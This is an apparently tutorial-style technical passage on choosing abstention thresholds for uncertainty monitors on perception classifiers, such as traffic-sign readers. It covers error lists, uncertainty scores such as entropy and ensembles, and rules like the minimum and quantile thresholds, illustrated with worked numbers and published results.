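# Setting an abstention threshold from a perception model's misclassified test examples, and what the false alarms cost

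## What an abstention threshold does

A perception model turns sensor data, such as a camera image, into a description of the surroundings that a machine can act on. Cars, aircraft and robots use such models to find pedestrians, runways and obstacles, but the models are sometimes wrong. An abstention threshold limits how uncertain a prediction can be before the system stops relying on it. At or above the threshold, the system withholds the prediction and does something more cautious, such as slowing down. One way to choose the threshold is to take the labelled test examples that the model got wrong, look at the uncertainty of each, and set the threshold low enough that the system would withhold those predictions.

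A traffic-sign classifier is a simple example of a perception model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs, has 43 classes of sign. The network in *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications* (2019) reached 99.27% accuracy on the benchmark's 12,630 test images, which leaves about 92 misread signs. Some misreadings are more dangerous than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives the lowest severity level to a pedestrian-crossing sign read as a school-crossing sign, but it gives a 30 limit read as an 80 a level that covers serious accidents.

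A classifier produces more than a label. Its last layer usually computes one raw number z for each class, and a function called softmax converts these into positive values that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here K is the number of classes. The prediction is the class with the largest value, and that value is the confidence. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde, 2025) shows a handwritten 6 for which the network gave 0.495 to the digit 6 and 0.491 to the digit 5. The prediction was right by a margin of 0.004. A control program that receives only the label "6" cannot distinguish this case from one where the confidence was 0.99.

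Confidence is unreliable on its own, though. Softmax only normalises a network's outputs, and it often gives high values to wrong answers, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. Designers therefore often compute a separate uncertainty score alongside the prediction, such as the entropy of the outputs (high when the probability is spread over several classes) or the disagreement within an ensemble of networks. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß (2023) put a component of this kind around a traffic-sign recogniser, using successive images of the same scene.

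Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, require only that the score rise with the likelihood of a wrong prediction, so it need not be a probability. A score of 0.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a threshold that suits one model and one kind of score may be useless for another.

### From the score to a fallback

The component that compares the score with the threshold is a runtime monitor, meaning that it checks the model while the system is operating rather than beforehand. Safety engineers' other names for such devices include checker, safety bag and guardian agent. If an input's uncertainty score u is less than the threshold t, the monitor accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it flags the prediction and starts a fallback. Weiss and Tonella's examples of a fallback are stopping a self-driving car at the side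 of the street and passing an image to a person to classify.

The monitor only switches the system from one mode to another. It does not correct the prediction or establish that it is wrong. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, describe a functional mode, in which the system uses the model's output, and a fallback mode, in which a separate, verified path takes over.

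A fallback can be much milder than stopping. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle that follows another at a controlled distance. A learned model estimates how much grip the leading vehicle has on the road. If that estimate is too low, the follower underestimates how hard the leader can brake and drives too close. When the estimate's uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit, an "uncertainty supervisor" replaces the estimate with the greatest grip the leader could have in the intended conditions. The follower then carries on driving, and the only effect of the flag is a longer gap.

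The rest of the method assumes that the fallback is safer than acting on a doubtful prediction. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explicitly motivates its measures with this assumption, stating that with a safe backup such as slowing down and stopping, unsafe situations arise only when the system acts on a wrong prediction.

### Four outcomes

On test data, where the right answers are known, each prediction is either correct or wrong and the monitor either accepts or flags it, which gives four outcomes. Accepting a correct prediction is normal operation, and flagging one is a false alarm. Flagging a wrong prediction catches the error in time, while accepting one is a missed error, which the system acts on.

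There are no labels in operation, so the system can record whether it flagged a prediction but not whether the prediction was right. The counts therefore have to come from tests.

The literature has at least two sets of names for these outcomes. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Evaluation of Deep Uncertainty Predictions for COVID-19 Detection*, call them true certainty, false certainty, true uncertainty and false uncertainty. Ferreira and colleagues treat the monitor as a detector of bad predictions, so a "positive" is a rejected input.

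| Outcome | Certainty names | Detector names | Name used from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | True certainty | True negative | Correct and accepted |
| Correct, flagged | False uncertainty | False positive | False alarm |
| Wrong, flagged | True uncertainty | True positive | Flagged error |
| Wrong, accepted | False certainty | False negative | Missed error |

Other papers combine the two properties, accuracy and certainty. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026), for example, uses categories such as "accurate & certain" and "inaccurate & certain".

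The names imply some judgement about the outcomes. Asgharnezhad and colleagues, who work on chest X-rays, call false uncertainty a fortunate outcome because the uncertain prediction was correct. In their setting, a flag leads to a second opinion from a doctor. False uncertainty is a worse outcome when it makes a car brake for no reason, and a car that did this at every tenth sign would be hard to sell.

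### The running example

Suppose a sign reader misclassifies 200 of 10,000 test images. At a certain threshold, the monitor flags 190 of those errors and 980 of the 9,800 correct predictions.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8,820 | 980 | 9,800 |
| Wrong | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 8,830 | 1,170 | 10,000 |

Four rates describe this table.

| Rate | Formula | Running example |
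|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | missed errors / all errors | 10 / 200 = 5% |
| False alarm rate | false alarms / all correct predictions | 980 / 9,800 = 10% |
| Flagged rate | all flagged inputs / all inputs | 1,170 / 10,000 = 11.7% |
| Remaining error rate | missed errors / all inputs | 10 / 10,000 = 0.1% |

The miss rate and the remaining error rate are easy to confuse because they describe the same images with different denominators. Here, the same ten images are 5% of the classifier's errors (the miss rate) and 0.1% of all its predictions (the remaining error rate). The remaining error rate equals the classifier's error rate multiplied by the miss rate (2% × 5%), so a team can lower it by training a better classifier or by catching more of the errors. The miss rate measures only how well the monitor catches the errors the classifier makes. If the classifier made twice as many errors with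 the same spread of scores, the miss rate would stay at 5%, but the remaining error rate would double.

One of these numbers alone is not enough to judge a monitor. A monitor can reach a miss rate and a remaining error rate of zero by flagging every input, but then the vehicle never leaves its fallback. It can also avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, which lets all 200 errors through. Henne and colleagues therefore report the remaining error rate together with a "remaining accuracy rate", the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly and the monitor accepts, which is 88.2% in the running example.

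Every error also has the same weight in these counts. Missing ten confusions between two crossing signs gives the same miss rate as missing ten confusions between 30 and 80 speed-limit signs. For this reason, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define measures of how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much the monitor reduces availability, the share of time in which the system does its normal job.

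### Why the threshold is hard to place

Lowering the threshold moves every prediction whose score lies between the new value and the old one from accepted to flagged, whether it is right or wrong. This can't increase the number of missed errors or reduce the number of false alarms. If every error had a higher score than every correct prediction, some threshold would avoid both. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, and any threshold in the overlap produces both missed errors and false alarms.

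Weiss and Tonella measured the effect on images of European traffic signs, many of them poor quality. Their plain network was right on 81% of the ordinary test images. They used its confidence as the score, treating low confidence as high uncertainty. They set two thresholds on separate validation data, one meant to allow about 1% false alarms and the other about 10%. The first two rows below are their results. The other two are calculated from those results and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

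| | No monitor | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Threshold for 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs accepted | 100% | 89% | 75% |
| Accuracy among accepted inputs | 81% | 90% | 97% |
| Remaining error rate | 19% | about 9% | about 2% |
| Miss rate | 100% | about 47% | about 12% |

The stricter threshold removes most of the errors that the looser one lets through, but it flags a quarter of all inputs. Roughly nine in ten of the first 11% of inputs that the monitor flags are errors, compared with only about half of the next 14%. This network is wrong on almost a fifth of its inputs, so there are many errors to find. With a better classifier, a smaller share of the flagged inputs are errors. In the running example, only 190 of the 1,170 flagged images are.

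How many correct predictions a model loses for a given cut in errors depends on the task. Henne and colleagues measured this trade-off across the whole range of thresholds for several kinds of score. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the remaining error rate could fall from 0.3% to below 0.1% with only a slight loss of accepted correct predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, cutting the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% lowered the remaining accuracy rate to 75%.

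### Why start from the errors

The miss rate depends only on the scores of the wrong predictions, so even ten thousand correct predictions do not show how many errors a given threshold would let through. Anyone who has to keep missed errors under a limit has to look at the errors at some point, and it seems sensible to look at them first.

Other ways of choosing the threshold are not based on the model's errors. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* uses the mean uncertainty over the validation data. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but the mean could lie above the uncertainty of most errors or below that of all of them. Another approach flags inputs that look unlike the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish this from detecting inputs on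 which the model fails, because a model can handle some unusual images well and fail on ordinary ones.

An abstention threshold can only work if errors tend to have high scores. There is evidence that they do, although some of it is weaker than it looks. In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) scored each MNIST image by the distance between the network's output and the average output for a class. They set the threshold for each class at the smallest distance of any wrong prediction. On the test images, the mean distance was 0.01 to 0.06 for correct predictions, depending on the digit, and 0.93 to 1.19 for errors. Only 4 of 9,838 correct test predictions reached the threshold.

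Geometry explains much of this clean separation. The table groups images by their true digit, and the distances for errors run up to 1.40. An output whose largest value belongs to a given digit cannot lie much more than 0.95 from that digit's average output, so these must be distances to the true class. A system in operation has no access to the true class. If it measured the distance to the predicted class instead, a confidently misread digit would be at a small distance and the monitor would accept it.

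Asgharnezhad and colleagues ran a fairer test because they computed entropy from the model's outputs without using the label. Errors had higher uncertainty on average. At a threshold of 0.3, their three methods flagged between 78% and 83% of the errors, along with 22% to 30% of the correct predictions. The test set had only about 130 images and a handful of errors, so the exact percentages are imprecise. The general pattern is still plausible, with most errors and some correct predictions above the threshold and a few errors below it.

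Weiss and Tonella argue that the threshold should depend only on the false alarms seen in validation data, because the failures available beforehand cannot represent all the unknown conditions that will cause failures in use. They are right about those failures, and this is the most serious problem for any threshold based on past errors. But their method sets the rate of false alarms without showing how many errors the monitor will catch. On their own traffic-sign data, a threshold chosen to give 1% false alarms missed nearly half of the errors, and nobody could have known that without examining the errors.

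## Preparing the test errors and their uncertainty scores

To examine the errors, a team needs a list of the inputs the model got wrong, with an uncertainty score for each. The threshold depends on which data the list comes from, what the team counts as an error and which uncertainty score it computes.

### Splitting the data

A team needs at least three separate sets of labelled data: a training set for the network, a threshold-setting set whose errors the team uses to choose the threshold, and a final evaluation set to measure how well that threshold works. Training images can't supply the errors because a network usually classifies nearly all of them correctly, and with more confidence than it has on new images.

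Using the same errors to choose the threshold and to judge it makes the threshold look better than it is. Suppose the team sets the threshold at the lowest score among the 200 errors in the running example. All 200 then score at or above it, so the miss rate on those images is 0%. This would happen with any score, even a random number assigned to each image. If the team then collects another 200 errors under the same conditions, the lowest of all 400 scores is equally likely to be in either batch, so there is a 50% chance that the new batch contains at least one missed error.

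Choosing between scores uses up data in the same way. If a team tries eight scores on the same errors and keeps the best, part of that score's lead is luck. In *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) had several settings to tune, so they divided the test set into one part for tuning and another for evaluation, and repeated this over ten random splits. However, halving the 10,000 images would leave about 100 errors in each half, which may be too few to set a reliable threshold. From here on, the 10,000 images are the threshold-setting set, and the final evaluation set is a separate collection.

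The team should assign images from a vehicle to these sets by drive or scene, not frame by frame. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second photographs the same sign many times as the car approaches, and the training part of the German traffic-sign benchmark has about 30 photographs of each physical sign. If the network misclassifies a bent or dirty sign in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, with almost the same score. A random split of the frames would put some of these near-copies in the threshold-setting set and others in the evaluation set, making the threshold look better than it is. Keeping each drive in one set prevents this unless two drives cover the same road, in which case the team should split by place.

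Near-copies also inflate the number of errors. Two hundred misread frames of 15 signs contain much less information than 200 misread frames of 200 signs, so the number of misread frames and the number of distinct signs are both worth recording.

### Deciding what counts as an error

The simplest rule counts every prediction that differs from the label as an error. A few common and possibly harmless confusions can then dominate the list. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a classifier of animals and vehicles that misclassified 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs. The next most common confusion, a cat misclassified as a bird, occurred only 28 times. A threshold based on these errors depends heavily on how the network scores cats and dogs, but confusing the two hardly matters if the system only has to distinguish animals from vehicles.

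A team can instead list only the dangerous confusions. Henne and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian classified as a static object that needs no special protection. If 60 of the 200 errors are dangerous, the lowest score among those 60 can't be below the lowest among all 200. A threshold set at that score is therefore the same or higher, and produces no more false alarms than before. But people then have an incentive to call an awkward error harmless, so the team should write down which confusions are dangerous before anyone looks at the scores.

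Missed objects are harder to handle because an object detector that fails to find a pedestrian usually produces no prediction, and so no score. If a detector misclassifies 200 objects and overlooks another 50, a threshold on the scores of detected objects can catch at most 200 of the 250 failures, so the miss rate can't fall below 20%, however low the threshold. The team should count overlooked objects separately and look for another way to catch them, such as a second sensor. The problem is smaller in segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel. The pixels of an overlooked pedestrian are wrongly labelled as road, but each still has a score.

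### Mislabelled images

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. If someone labelled a 30 sign as an 80 and the network reads it correctly, the comparison records an error. Such images can greatly distort the threshold because their uncertainty scores are mostly low, like those of other correct predictions.

Suppose 0.3% of the labels in the running example are wrong, or 30 images. The network is right about 98% of the time, so about 29 of the 200 listed errors are correct predictions. The lowest score on the list probably belongs to one of these 29. If they are typical correct predictions, their lowest score is on average below about 97% of all correct predictions' scores. If the team sets the threshold at the lowest score on the list, even this small share of wrong labels would make the monitor flag nearly every image.

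Rechecking 200 images takes much less work than rechecking 10,000. The reviewers should not see the network's answer or its score, and the set should include some images the network got right, so that the reviewers don't know which labels are in doubt. The errors with the lowest scores are the most likely to be labelling mistakes, but any genuine errors among them are the confident ones that matter most when setting the threshold, so it would be a bad idea to delete them just because they look like outliers.

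An error will also be missing from the list if the label and the network are wrong in the same way. This should be rare with human labels, but it is a concern when another network produced the labels, since two networks may well misclassify the same signs. The only way to find these errors is to check a sample of the predictions counted as correct.

An ambiguous image, such as a sign that nobody can read, has no clearly wrong label to fix. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, used versions of the CIFAR photograph collections that several people had relabelled, and found that abstention worked less well on the images where the annotators disagreed more. They recommend collecting repeated labels, which at least shows which images are ambiguous. These images should normally stay on the list, because the system should hand an unreadable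 sign to the fallback.

### Formulas for the score

The simplest score is 1 minus the confidence, or top-class probability:

u = 1 − max p_i

Entropy uses the probabilities of all K classes:

H(p) = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

With base-2 logarithms, entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log K, when all classes are equally likely. Entropy and 1 − confidence put images in the same order when there are two classes, but the orders can differ when there are more. For example, an output split 0.5 and 0.5 between two classes has an entropy of 1. An output with 0.6 on one class and 0.04 on each of ten others has higher confidence but also higher entropy, about 2.3.

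Other scores need several predictions for the same image, which can come from M different networks or from M randomised runs of one network. Write p^(m) for the probabilities from run m and p̄ for their average. Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

MI = H(p̄) − [H(p^(1)) + … + H(p^(M))] / M

Ensemble variance measures how far the individual probabilities spread around their average. One version looks only at the predicted class c:

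V = [(p_c^(1) − p̄_c)² + … + (p_c^(M) − p̄_c)²] / M

The table works these out for two networks and two classes, with 1 − confidence and entropy computed from the averaged probabilities.

| Outputs of the two networks | 1 − confidence | Entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
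| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.16 |

In the second row, both networks have low confidence, perhaps because the image is blurred. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. In the third row, each network is fairly confident but their predictions differ, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that this distinction is a modelling convention and not a property of the data.

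The distinction matters less for catching errors than one might expect. The prediction is close to a coin toss in both the second and third rows, but mutual information and variance are zero in the second, as they are in the first. Relying on either score alone would be risky if many of the model's errors come from blurred images. If both networks gave 0.99 to the same wrong class, all four scores would be low, and no threshold on them could catch the error without also flagging many correct predictions.

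Entropy also doesn't depend on which classes are competing. A tie between a 30 sign and an 80 sign gets the same value as a tie between two crossing signs. To account for the classes, Dadalto and colleagues learn a weight d(i, j) for each pair from examples of correct and wrong predictions, then sum d(i, j) · p_i · p_j over all pairs. The weights reflect which pairs of probabilities tend to occur together in errors, so they don't measure how dangerous an error is. Learning them takes hundreds or a few thousand labelled examples, which must come from outside the final evaluation set.

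### Methods that produce the scores

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units during training. If it stays on in operation, each run uses a slightly different network and gives a slightly different answer. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. These networks usually end up with more varied solutions than the dropout runs do, and Gillis and Trappenberg consider this the main reason ensembles give better uncertainty estimates.

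Two other methods need only one run. A learned-confidence network has an extra output c between 0 and 1. Training replaces each probability p_i with c · p_i + (1 − c) · y_i, where y_i is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A low c moves the probabilities towards the true answer and reduces the ordinary training loss. A penalty of −λ log c grows as c falls, so training lowers c mainly where the network would otherwise be badly wrong. In operation, the uncertainty score is 1 − c.

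An evidential network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_i for each of the K classes instead of softmax values. With S = (e_1 + 1) + … + (e_K + 1), the probability of class i is (e_i + 1)/S and the uncertainty is K/S, which equals 1 when there is no evidence for any class. The method takes little compute to run, but Gillis and Trappenberg report that it is sensitive to a term in the training loss and tends to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data.

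| Method | Networks to train | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence or entropy of one network | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | often 10 to 100 |
| Deep ensemble | often 5 | often 5 |
| Learned confidence | 1, with an extra output | 1 |
| Evidential network | 1, with a different loss | 1 |

The number of dropout runs matters in a vehicle because running them in sequence takes time. If a network takes 5 milliseconds per image, 100 runs take half a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. Parallel hardware shortens the delay but adds cost and uses more power.

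### An early comparison

In 2020, Henne and colleagues compared plain softmax confidence with these four methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign dataset. For each method, they moved the threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005 and plotted a curve of the remaining accuracy rate against the remaining error rate. Comparing these curves is fairer than comparing the methods at one fixed threshold, because their scores have different scales.

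Deep ensembles gave the best curve on all three datasets. At the CIFAR-10 threshold mentioned earlier, which cut the remaining errors to 2% of all images, the monitor accepted about 77% of the images, and the model misclassified 2.6% of those. The monitor missed about one error in six and flagged correct predictions on roughly 13% of all images.

On traffic signs, softmax confidence came surprisingly close to dropout and learned confidence, but its curve stopped early, and the other methods could reduce the remaining error rate further. The evidential network performed so poorly on the signs that Henne and colleagues left it out of those results.

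These rankings are now mostly of historical interest. Most of the results come from a small network with six convolutional layers, but those for learned confidence come from VGG16, a much deeper network on which it worked better. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the method with that of the network. Softmax confidence was much less useful on VGG16, and dropout produced almost no variation there, so the best score for one network may be a poor choice for another.

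### Which scores separate errors best now

Most recent benchmarks report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. In *Identifying Incorrect Classifications with Balanced Uncertainty*, Li, Zheng and Zhang (2021) found that Monte Carlo dropout had an AUROC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.84 for confidence, but that both had about 0.93 on photographs of house numbers.

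For a team that can train and run several networks, the best recent evidence still favours deep ensembles. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) tested them on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and on MUAD, which contains driving scenes in which the network classifies every pixel. The table shows the share of predictions each method could accept while keeping errors to 5% of those accepted.

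| Method | ImageNet: accuracy on all images | ImageNet: images accepted | MUAD: pixels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.7% | 64.2% | 96.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | not tested | not tested | 94.3% |
| Packed ensemble (several small networks in one) | 79.2% | 62.0% | 97.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 82.2% | 67.6% | 98.5% |

Dropout did worse than the single network on the driving scenes, partly because it also made the classifications less accurate. On ImageNet, the ensemble lowered the error rate among accepted images from 5.0% to 4.4%, averaged over all possible thresholds. With perfect uncertainty scores, the rate would have been about 2.0% for the single network and 1.7% for the ensemble, because the ensemble makes fewer errors. By this calculation, higher accuracy accounts for about half of the improvement, and better separation of errors from correct classifications accounts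 for the rest. Lafage and colleagues used three networks in their ImageNet ensemble, which triples the computing, and a gain of this size may not justify that.

With a single network, plain confidence is hard to beat. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 19 existing scores, including confidence, with a new one. On a vision transformer, a common modern type of network, confidence had an AUROC of 0.854 and none of the other 18 did better. Distance to the nearest training images scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The new score combines confidence with a measure of how unusual an image's internal features are for its predicted class. It improved the AUROC by only 0.001 on this network and by about 0.009 on a weaker one. These results are averages over deliberately altered or unusual images, and the comparison didn't include ensembles or dropout, so it doesn't establish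 that confidence is the best score for ordinary road images.

*ShiftGuard* supports the same conclusion on unaltered images. Confidence and entropy had nearly identical AUROCs, differing only in the third decimal place. Errors were on average further than correct predictions from the typical features of their predicted class (0.71 against 0.56), but this distance separated errors from correct predictions less well than confidence or entropy did, and adding it to them made the result worse. Shin and Kim's explanation is that most such distances measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which confidence already reflects. They therefore removed that part of the features before measuring anything.

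There are exceptions. In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) studied models such as CLIP, which match images to text descriptions and often assign high confidence to errors. A score based on the consistency of features within each class detected these errors better and needed as few as 10 training images per class. No single score was best across all settings in a medical-image benchmark cited in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026).

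A sensible default is a deep ensemble where the hardware allows it, and 1 − confidence otherwise. A more elaborate method should have to beat these on the team's own threshold-setting data. It would be better to compare methods by their false alarm rates at the miss rate the system can tolerate, say 5%, than by AUROC, which averages over all thresholds when the vehicle will use only one. Dadalto and colleagues found that methods with similar AUROCs differed in the share of errors that got through when the detector accepted 95% of correct predictions.

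### Calibration and separation

A well-calibrated score can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, so good calibration alone is not enough reason to choose it. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct.

Two hypothetical networks each classify 9,800 of 10,000 images correctly. The first gives every prediction a confidence of 0.98. It is perfectly calibrated, but because every image has the same score, any threshold flags all of them or none. The second gives 0.70 to each correct prediction and 0.60 to each error. It is badly calibrated, since it is always right at 0.70 and always wrong at 0.60, but a threshold of 0.35 on 1 − confidence flags all 200 errors with no false alarms.

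Recalibration could turn the second network's 0.70 into 1 and its 0.60 into 0. The scores would then be calibrated, but the monitor would gain no new ability. Rabanser and Papernot argue that, in general, correcting scores without changing their order leaves the same choice of which inputs to accept. Averaging an ensemble can change the order, and in their experiments on CIFAR-100 this improved abstention the most.

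Temperature scaling, the most common form of recalibration, is a partial exception. It divides all of a network's raw outputs by a number T before the softmax. Rabanser and Papernot point out that this can change the ranking of confidences, although *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* states that it leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, an image with raw outputs of 3, 2 and −10 has a confidence of 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 2. An image with raw outputs of 3, 1 and 1 goes from 0.79 to 0.58, so the order of the two images reverses. In practice the effect tends to be tiny. Lafage and colleagues found that temperature scaling changed the average error rate among accepted ImageNet images from 5.00% to 4.99% for a single network.

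A poorly calibrated confidence score can still help separate errors from correct predictions. The network in *ShiftGuard* had an average confidence of 0.981 on a set of images but was right on only 92.4% of them, and its confidence still predicted errors better than the feature distance did.

However, even a harmless rescaling changes the scores, so a threshold of 0.35 means something different after a change of temperature. Retraining the network or adding members to an ensemble can also change the scores. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) therefore derives a separate threshold for each of its ensembles and never ranks their raw scores together. A team should likewise fix the network, the temperature and the number of runs before computing the scores of the 200 errors, and recompute them if any of these changes.

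## Turning the errors' uncertainty values into a threshold

Once a team has a checked list of errors with their scores, it needs a rule for turning the list into a single number. Ten scores are enough to compare the common rules. Suppose a sign reader has made ten errors with these entropies:

0.31, 0.62, 0.70, 0.74, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97, 1.10

### Rules that use only the errors

In the rules below, s_1 to s_n are the error scores in order, starting with the lowest, and t is the threshold.

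```
Minimum:       t = s_1

Low quantile:  choose an allowed miss rate m
               k = m × n, rounded down
               t = s_(k+1)

Mean:          t = (s_1 + … + s_n) / n

Median:        t = the middle score
               (halfway between the two middle scores if n is even)

Per class:     for each class c:
                   collect the errors in which the model predicted c
                   apply one of the rules above to get t_c
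```

The first four rules give very different results on the ten scores.

| Rule | Threshold | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.31 | 0 of 10 |
| Low quantile, 10% allowed | 0.62 | 1 of 10 |
| Low quantile, 20% allowed | 0.70 | 2 of 10 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 4 of 10 |
| Median | 0.825 | 5 of 10 |

Under the low-quantile rule, the team decides in advance how many of the listed errors the monitor may miss. If it allows none, the threshold is the minimum score among those errors. For the 200 errors in the running example, an allowed miss rate of 5% gives k = 10, so the threshold is the eleventh-lowest score and the monitor misses the ten errors below it.

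When the list is short, small details of the code can affect which errors are missed. Many statistics programs interpolate between neighbouring scores to compute a quantile. For the 5% quantile of the ten scores, the usual method gives 0.45, which misses one error in ten, twice the allowed rate. If the code flags only scores greater than t, the minimum rule misses the error that set the threshold. Rounding the threshold up has the same effect, so any rounding should be downwards.

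The mean and the median are poor safety limits because they describe a typical error. A threshold at the median misses about half of the listed errors, however good the uncertainty score is. A threshold at the mean has no fixed miss rate, and it can rise because of an error the monitor would have caught anyway. If the most uncertain error had an entropy of 3.10 instead of 1.10, the mean would rise from 0.79 to 0.99 and the monitor would miss nine of the ten errors. Either rule might be acceptable where a missed error does little harm and each flag takes a lot of resources to handle.

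### A separate threshold for each class

Some classes have higher scores than others even when the model is right, so a single threshold can be too strict for one class and too loose for another. Suppose the model predicted a 30 sign in five of the ten errors, with scores of 0.31, 0.74, 0.85, 0.93 and 1.10, and an 80 sign in the other five, with scores of 0.62, 0.70, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.97. Applying the minimum rule to each predicted class separately gives a threshold of 0.31 for images read as 30 and 0.62 for images read as 80. The monitor still catches all ten errors, but it no longer flags an image read as 80 with a score of 0.5.

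The grouping has to use the predicted class, because that is the only class available in operation. An 80 sign that the model classifies as a 30 belongs in the list for 30.

Splitting the list also leaves few errors in each part. Two hundred errors spread over 43 classes of traffic sign average fewer than five per class, and some classes will have none. An empty list has no minimum, and a program that treats the minimum as infinity will never flag that class. It is safer to use the threshold from the whole list for any class with too few errors, or to group similar classes, such as all speed limits.

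*Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) sets a separate threshold for each disease in each dataset, using a quantile of entropy on held-out validation data rather than a list of errors. The classifier often rejected 10–25% of the cases, and its ranking of diseased above healthy images stayed the same or improved for most diseases.

### One confidently wrong prediction

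The error at 0.31 alone determines the minimum rule's threshold. Without it, the minimum would double to 0.62, while the mean would rise only from 0.79 to 0.84 and the median from 0.825 to 0.85. If that error's uncertainty were 0.05 instead, the minimum would fall to 0.05, but the quantile rule's threshold with one miss allowed would stay at 0.62.

Lowering the threshold can flag many more inputs. In a 2025 study of MNIST digits, Sikar and colleagues scored each image by the distance between the network's output and the average output for the predicted class. A threshold of 0.6 flagged 0.7% of the 60,000 training images, 0.3 flagged 2.8%, and 0.05 flagged 8.2%. If the lowest-scoring error sets the threshold, a single error at 0.05 could therefore produce about twelve times as many flags as a lowest error at 0.6.

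Before deciding whether to keep such an error, the team should recheck its label and, if the list is meant to hold only dangerous confusions, confirm that this is one of them. Two other checks are worth making:

1. Is the score right? Someone should recompute it from the stored image with the same network, settings and number of runs as the vehicle will use. A damaged file or a different crop can produce a score that would never occur on the road.
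2. Does the image belong in the data? A sign photographed inside a museum may not, but the team must then remove all museum images, including those the network classified correctly.

If these checks give no reason to remove the error, it should stay. The team can either accept the lower threshold or keep the threshold at 0.62 and record the error as an allowed miss.

Deleting the error instead of allowing one miss would also give a threshold of 0.62, but the team would then report no misses among nine errors rather than one among ten. The report of one miss among ten is correct, and from it, whoever assesses the vehicle can learn that the monitor doesn't catch a known failure.

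It also helps to check whether the error is part of a pattern. If a longer list had six errors near 0.31, all on "30" speed-limit signs partly covered by snow, the model would have a systematic weakness. Adding snowy signs to the training data, or comparing the prediction with a map of speed limits, would probably do more good than flagging thousands of correct predictions to catch those six errors.

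### The minimum rule on digits and photographs

In 2024, Sikar and colleagues applied the minimum rule, class by class, to two classifiers. One was a small convolutional network for the MNIST digits, and the other was a vision transformer with 86.4 million parameters for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their method had five steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep the correct predictions.
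2. For each class, average the softmax outputs of those predictions. The result, called the centroid, is a list of ten probabilities.
3. Compute the distance between a network output p and a centroid c: d = √((p_1 − c_1)² + … + (p_10 − c_10)²).
4. Set each class's threshold at the smallest distance from an incorrect prediction to that class's centroid.
5. Pass any prediction at or above the threshold to a person.

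They expected every prediction below the threshold to be correct, and the price appeared to be tiny.

| Correct predictions at or above the threshold | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 28 of 59,074 (0.05%) | 112 of 42,351 (0.26%) |
| Test images | 4 of 9,838 (0.04%) | 4 of 9,873 (0.04%) |

The four flagged digits were a 0, a 3, a 6 and an 8. The four flagged photographs showed two cats, a dog and a plane. The details of the experiment don't support a result as strong as catching every error while flagging only one correct prediction in about 2,500.

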